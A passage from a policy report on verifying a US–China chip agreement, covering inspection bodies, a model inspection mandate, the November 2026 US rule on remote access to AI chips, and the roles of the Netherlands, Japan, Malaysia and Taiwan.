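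The promise was hard to check, because an accuser had to show that a theft took place, that the Chinese government was behind it or knew about it, and that the purpose was commercial. Private security firms could help mostly with the first. CrowdStrike, an American firm, reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese government had tried to break into the systems of seven of its customers, all in technology or pharmaceuticals, within about three weeks of the promise, starting the day after it was announced.

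In June 2016 FireEye, another American firm, reported that it had counted more than sixty successful break-ins by China-based groups in February 2013 and fewer than ten in May 2016. But the decline had started in mid-2014, over a year before the promise. FireEye also credited Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces, public exposure of the hackers and American pressure, which included criminal charges against five Chinese officers in May 2014. Each firm saw mainly its own customers' networks, and a fall in detected break-ins could mean that the hackers had become more careful. In November 2018 a senior official at the National Security Agency said that China had gone well beyond the bounds of the agreement, but Beijing denied it.

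So the promise may have helped for a while, but the firms' figures can't show how much. The figures gave outsiders evidence to debate without revealing government secrets. But China had no reason to accept the firms as neutral, because both were American and sold protection against Chinese hackers.

China's distrust also had a more basic cause. The World Economic Forum's *Getting to Yes with China in cyberspace* summarises a study which found that the Americans believed they could catch China cheating, while the Chinese doubted they could catch the United States. The side that is worse at detecting cheating then sees an agreement as a trap. The study suggested that Washington share some of its methods for tracing attacks if China accepted common standards of evidence and committed to prosecuting offenders. For chips, the equivalent would be to train Chinese inspectors and let them carry out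 inspections.

### Comparing the candidates

| Candidate | Access | Skill | Independence | Secrecy | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN agency | Broad, if both governments sign | Would have to hire chip experts | Member states compete over appointments | Staff from many countries | Members' dues, which may arrive late |
| Neutral states | By invitation | Varies a lot | Depends on their trade and alliances | Fairly good in a small team | Their own budgets |
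| Private auditors | By contract | Strong on records, weaker on hardware | The client usually pays | Used to keeping business secrets | Fees |
| Security firms | Mostly their own customers | Strong on networks and software | Close to their home governments | Good, but rivals will suspect spying | Sales |
| Scientists | By invitation | Strong on methods | Often depend on state money | They like to publish | Short-term grants |

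There are fewer neutral states than there used to be. Sweden, one of the four countries on the Korean commission, joined NATO in 2024. Switzerland adopted European sanctions on Russia in 2022, and Moscow then stopped treating it as neutral. Both countries would be more acceptable to Washington than to Beijing. Singapore has good relations with Washington and Beijing, but many chips pass through it, so it would be inspecting a trade its own firms take part in.

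Private auditors are easy to hire, but governments can easily intimidate them. In March 2023, Chinese police raided the Beijing office of Mintz Group, an American firm that investigates companies for clients, and detained five of its Chinese staff. Audits may not create much trust either. According to a Geopolitechs commentary, companies have spent billions on independent audits and local data storage without ending the suspicion between the two countries. Governments may also distrust foreign security firms. The United States banned the sale of software from Russia's Kaspersky in 2024 because it feared what Moscow could make the company do, and China could object to the American firm CrowdStrike on the same grounds.

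For counting chips, a combination of these bodies would probably work best. Argentina and Brazil have inspected each other's nuclear sites for more than thirty years, and American and Chinese inspectors could similarly work in pairs, one from each country. Private auditors could check the paperwork, and scientists could design the tests. Outsiders from other countries are most useful for making rulings, because the paired inspectors would disagree.

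### A model mandate

The text below could replace the last paragraph of the draft clause. All the numbers are illustrative.

1. **Jobs.** An inspection office counts chips and reports what it finds. A panel of three rules on disputes. A bank in a third country holds the deposits. Nobody works for more than one of them.
2. **Access.** Inspectors may enter the agreed rooms of any listed data centre with 24 hours' notice. They visit at least ten sites a year, chosen by lot. Each government approves a pool of inspectors and issues their visas in advance. It may reject a few names a year, but the pool must never fall below thirty.
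3. **Appointment.** The governments agree on fifteen possible panel members when they sign. For each dispute, each government strikes out four, and a lottery picks three of the remaining seven. Names stay on the list until the governments agree on replacements.
4. **Deadlines.** The office reports a shortage within five days. The panel rules by the end of the sixty days that the earlier penalty schedule allows for explanation and consultation. If it misses the deadline, the office's finding stands until it rules.
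5. **Proof.** A count is enough to establish a shortage. A finding that a government took the chips, or helped someone else to take them, needs clear and convincing evidence that the accused government has been able to answer.
6. **Confidentiality.** Both governments approve the security of the office's building. The office publishes the count and whether inspectors got in. Everything else goes into a closed annex. Inspectors may receive tips from intelligence agencies but may not pass anything back.
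7. **Funding.** Each government pays half the budget two years in advance.
8. **Protection.** Both governments exempt the office, its equipment and its suppliers from their sanctions and export controls. Inspectors have diplomatic immunity for their work.
9. **Consequences.** A confirmed shortage triggers a payment from the deposit, and a refused inspection stops deliveries, as in the penalty schedule. If the panel finds that a government was involved, deliveries stop for a year.

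The fifth paragraph uses two standards of proof because the penalties differ so much. If F is the harm done by punishing an honest party and M is the harm done by letting a cheat go, punishing makes sense when the probability of guilt is above:

F ÷ (F + M)

If a false accusation and a missed cheat are equally bad, as they might be when only a deposit is at stake, the panel need only be more than 50 per cent sure that cheating occurred. If stopping all deliveries over a false accusation is nine times as bad as missing a real cheat, the panel should be at least 90 per cent sure.

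A fee on each chip would be an easier way to raise money than payments in advance. At $100 a chip, sales of 200,000 chips a year would bring in $20 million. But any finding that stopped deliveries would also stop the office's income, which could discourage its staff from reporting one.

The centre that evaluates Huawei's equipment in Britain is a precedent for the shared building. British security teams judged its new premises secure enough for their purposes, and Huawei approved the premises for holding all its source code.

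The mandate has two weak points. China can still turn inspectors away and accept the loss of deliveries, and the mandate so far covers inspections only in China. Beijing would have a much better reason to sign if the same office also checked, under the same rules on access and proof, that Chinese magnets stayed in American car plants.

### Signs of capture or paralysis

An outside body can go wrong slowly, while its reports still look normal. Some things to watch for:

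- The inspectors' figures always match the declarations exactly, as they did in North Korea.
- The same complaint appears in report after report and nothing follows, as with Huawei's late hardware.
- The monitor would lose money if it found a breach.
- Inspectors take jobs with the companies they used to inspect.
- Visas take longer to arrive than the notice period for a visit.
- Reports that might spoil a summit come out the week after it.
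- The names on the panel's list retire and the governments can't agree on new ones. The WTO's Appellate Body stopped working in much this way.
- Only one government ever complains about the body. This one is hard to read, because the body may be biased against that government, or the government may be cheating.

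## Bringing in the countries that make or pass on the technology

A rule between two powers can fail in a country that never agreed to it. The model mandate lets inspectors enter a data centre in Shanghai, but not a warehouse in Malaysia. If a trader in Malaysia bought the forty missing chips, neither the United States nor China has a right to look for them there.

### How a rule leaks

Resale is the simplest way for restricted technology to leak. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that supplies Chinese firms with computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia, is under criminal investigation in the United States on suspicion of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 but did not check the company's premises until June 2025, with help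 from Singapore's police. Politics may also have slowed enforcement, as Trump suggested that his commerce secretary may have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China.

A Chinese firm can also rent chips that stay abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that selling computing power over a network fell outside export law, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A company that could not buy advanced chips for Shanghai could generally rent them in Malaysia. The draft clause on AI chips has the same gap because its annual cap does not count computing that Chinese firms rent abroad.

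Another supplier can replace technology that a government withholds from a rival or excludes from its own market. When China restricted purchases of Micron's memory chips in 2023, the obvious replacements came from Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea. The Financial Times reported that the United States had already asked South Korea to discourage the two companies from filling the gap. Staying outside a restriction becomes more profitable as more suppliers join it, because they leave more business for those that don't.

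### The American rule of November 2026

On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department released a rule aimed at resale and remote renting. The rule is in force. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's text, it is an interim final rule that takes effect on publication, and it appeared in the Federal Register on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The public can comment until 19 January, and the bureau may revise the rule. Ganglani described the controls as proposed, while the Associated Press, in a story on ABC News, reported that they took effect immediately.

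Part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, subject to the exemption for American-owned companies described earlier. The commerce secretary can add countries to the list, which matters because smugglers can move to an unlisted country faster than officials can write a new rule.

The part on remote computing applies worldwide. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that provides a large amount of computing to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold is a combined processing score of 12 million. At about 15,800 for each H200, that comes to:

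12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

A data centre in Malaysia could therefore rent 700 H200s to a Chinese company without this licence, but not 1,000. Sites networked to work as a single unit count together, which avoids the weakness of a limit on individual chips. A company might still rent 700 chips at each of ten unconnected sites, where it could hardly train one large model but could run copies of a finished one.

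The requirement also applies if a data centre takes on Chinese customers after it has received the chips. Centres already above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which products or videos to show a user. This spares a lot of harmless business, but a data centre would have to establish that its customer was recommending videos and not training a more general model. The data centre has a financial incentive to accept the customer's account, because it earns money from the business.

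The bureau wants to make it harder for Chinese companies to train advanced AI models on American chips abroad. It fears that such models could help with weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation. It also threatens governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status under American export law. Malaysia could therefore be penalised for the conduct of a company it did not know was breaking the rule.

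China's foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", its usual term for applying one country's law inside another, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reported that the commerce ministry objected to American interference in China's trade with other countries and promised countermeasures if the United States persisted. But China has written long-arm rules too. Its suspended rare-earth controls of October 2025 would have required a Chinese licence for certain goods made abroad if Chinese rare earths accounted for as little as 0.1 per cent of their value.

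Malaysia, which has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, told data-centre operators to comply with US AI chip rules, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that Malaysia planned to notify 117 approved projects once Washington officially communicated the requirements, and that it was investigating alleged re-exports.

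By 1 December, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim had accepted the rule for American firms but rejected limits on investors from elsewhere (The Straits Times, *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms*, 2026). This seems to conflict with the American text, which exempts American-owned buyers and restricts other buyers. Anwar then asked two ministers to assess the effects, with tens of thousands of jobs possibly at stake (The Straits Times, *Malaysian PM Anwar wants ministers to assess impact of US chip restrictions*, 2026).

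### Dutch and Japanese machines

The Netherlands and Japan have more leverage than Malaysia because they make machines that chip factories cannot easily replace. The most important are lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon. A government has more leverage when fewer other countries make the same machine.

| Equipment | Main makers outside China | Who has to hold back |
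|---|---|---|
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography, for the smallest circuits | ASML | The Netherlands |
| Immersion lithography, an older method | ASML and Nikon | The Netherlands and Japan |
| Etching and coating tools | American and Japanese firms | The United States and Japan, with Chinese makers catching up |

The Dutch government can stop sales of the most advanced machines by itself, and it has never let ASML ship one to China. When several countries make substitutes, all of them have to refuse to sell. Suppose three governments each have a 90 per cent chance of refusing in a given year, independently of one another and of previous years. The chance that all three refuse is about 73 per cent (0.9³) for one year and about 21 per cent for five years in a row.

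In early 2023 the United States persuaded Japan and the Netherlands to tighten their export controls. Japan's new limits on 23 types of chipmaking equipment took effect that July, and Dutch licensing of more immersion lithography machines followed in September, which gave Chinese buyers time to stock up. In the first half of 2024 nearly half of ASML's machine sales by value went to China, partly because the company was filling old orders.

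In December 2024 the United States extended its export controls to more equipment made abroad and added controls on the fast memory used in AI chips, as Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) describes. The equipment rule exempted exports from about thirty countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, which had controls of their own. South Korea, Singapore and Malaysia were not exempt. ABC News reported that some senators now want to compel the Dutch and Japanese to match American restrictions.

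Washington has some leverage over these countries, since ASML's most advanced machines use a light source made in California. But China provided over a third of ASML's revenue in 2024, so complying with US restrictions is expensive. The leverage will also weaken as China develops its own machines. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype extreme-ultraviolet machine, though it had not yet made working chips.

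Supplier states can obstruct efforts to loosen export controls as well as efforts to tighten them. If Washington offered Beijing better chipmaking machines in exchange for inspections, the Dutch government would still have to license the ones ASML supplied.

### What the Nexperia dispute cost

Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by China's Wingtech, makes simple chips that cars use by the hundred. Wingtech had been on the American Entity List since December 2024. The Affiliates Rule, issued at the end of September 2025, extended the same restrictions to Nexperia.

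On 30 September the Dutch economy minister used a 1952 law to take the power to block Nexperia's major decisions. He said he feared that its chief executive was moving production and know-how to China. The minister denied acting under American pressure, but court papers showed that American officials had told the Dutch in June that the chief executive would almost certainly have to go if Nexperia wanted an exemption. A court in Amsterdam suspended the chief executive in early October.

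China responded on 4 October by banning exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations. About 70 per cent of the chips Nexperia made in Europe went to China for packaging, so its European factories could not simply sell their output at home. Within weeks carmakers were running short of chips, and Honda stopped production at a plant in Mexico.

Relief came largely from the truce that Trump and Xi reached in Busan. China began granting exemptions, and the United States suspended the Affiliates Rule from 10 November (Federal Register, 2025). The Dutch minister suspended his order nine days later. Even then, the company's European and Chinese halves kept fighting over silicon wafer supplies, and in February 2026 the Amsterdam court ordered an investigation into its management.

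Washington only partly caused the dispute, because the Dutch government had its own worries about the company. But the Netherlands faced an American restriction and a Chinese countermeasure at the same time, and it was not at the meeting that produced the agreement easing both.

### How Europe contested a two-country deal

A country outside the deal can also challenge it. Under its 1986 chip agreement with the United States, Japan monitored the prices of chips sold in Europe as well, so European computer makers faced higher prices even though their governments had not joined the agreement. The European Community complained under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which forbids most export restrictions other than taxes.

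Japan argued that its companies were free to ignore the government's advice on prices. In a report adopted in May 1988, the GATT panel asked whether the government had given firms enough reason to comply, and whether the system depended essentially on government action. The Japanese authorities collected data on costs and prices and pressed firms not to sell below cost. The panel concluded that this amounted to an unlawful export restriction, as did delays of up to three months in issuing export licences.

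In another part of the case, the panel rejected the Community's argument that the promise of a larger foreign share of Japan's market favoured American firms, because it found no proof that Japan had treated other foreign suppliers worse.

Japan then loosened its monitoring. In 1990 the Community itself accepted minimum prices from Japanese memory-chip makers after an anti-dumping case, so its objection seems to have been partly about who would set the price.

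The ruling matters for an exchange of chips for magnets. If China reserved magnets for American car plants and European plants ran short, the European Union could complain to the WTO, and China could not defend the arrangement by calling it voluntary guidance. It would probably invoke the WTO's security exception instead. The lack of a working Appellate Body would stop a case against the United States but not this one, because the EU and China both belong to a substitute appeals system.

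### Four ways to involve other countries

**Binding them by extraterritorial law** is the fastest option because it needs nobody's agreement. It works best where every supplier depends on the same American software or parts. It can also go too far. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) would have created a worldwide licensing system for AI chips, but after protests from industry and allies, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework. The November 2026 rule formally rescinds it. The approach is failing if trade keeps moving to unlisted countries, or if foreign firms start replacing American parts to escape the law. If it were applied alongside a US–China agreement, Beijing could also see it as a way of tightening the terms without renegotiating them.

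**Inviting these countries to sign** the agreement lets them set conditions, as Malaysia is trying to do. Once they sign, their own customs officers and courts have a duty to act, so American agents no longer need to ask for help case by case. But signatories do not always enforce the rules equally. During the Cold War, Japan and Norway belonged to CoCom, the Western group that restricted exports to the Soviet bloc, yet a Japanese and a Norwegian company secretly supplied equipment that helped the Soviet Union make quieter submarine propellers. A country that signs but never refuses a licence or prosecutes a smuggler may not be enforcing the rules, especially if its chip imports far exceed what its data centres can use.

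**Paying them to cooperate** is fairer to countries that lose business, and it can work even if they do not share American fears about China. The payment could be chip quotas, investment or lower tariffs. In October 2025 Malaysia promised to align itself with American export controls as part of a trade agreement that set most American tariffs on its goods at 19 per cent. Courts later struck down the emergency tariffs behind that offer, so Malaysia had less reason to keep its promise. The payment must also exceed what the country earns from letting technology leak to China, and China can make a counter-offer. If each renewal costs more while diversion stays the same, the country is taking the payment without cooperating.

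Building a wider forum from the start would give the Netherlands, Japan and Malaysia a say before the two powers settled terms that affect them. It would also reduce the risk of a later challenge like Europe's. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which began meeting in 1975 after India's first nuclear test, is a useful model because both the United States and China belong to it. Its members tell each other when they refuse a sale of listed dual-use goods, and are supposed to consult before selling the same item to the same buyer. Similar rules for chips would help stop one supplier from making a sale that another had refused.

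The Nuclear Suppliers Group decides by consensus and cannot punish anyone. In 2008 Washington pressed it to exempt India from its usual rules, and China later supplied reactors to Pakistan under an exception that other members disputed. A chip forum could fail if its largest members won exceptions like these, or if it spent years on procedure while firms made their own arrangements. More members also mean more governments that can hold out for better terms.

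For AI chips, a small group is probably the best compromise. The United States and China could draft the main terms, consulting the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea, Malaysia and Singapore, and offer those countries reliable access to chips in return for joining. Countries that joined would report re-exports and large rentals and admit the same inspectors.

Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, is the hardest supplier to include. Beijing regards the island as part of China and would not sign a treaty with it as a state. But both already belong to the WTO, where Taiwan is a "separate customs territory", and to the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum, where it is "Chinese Taipei". A chip agreement could use either designation.
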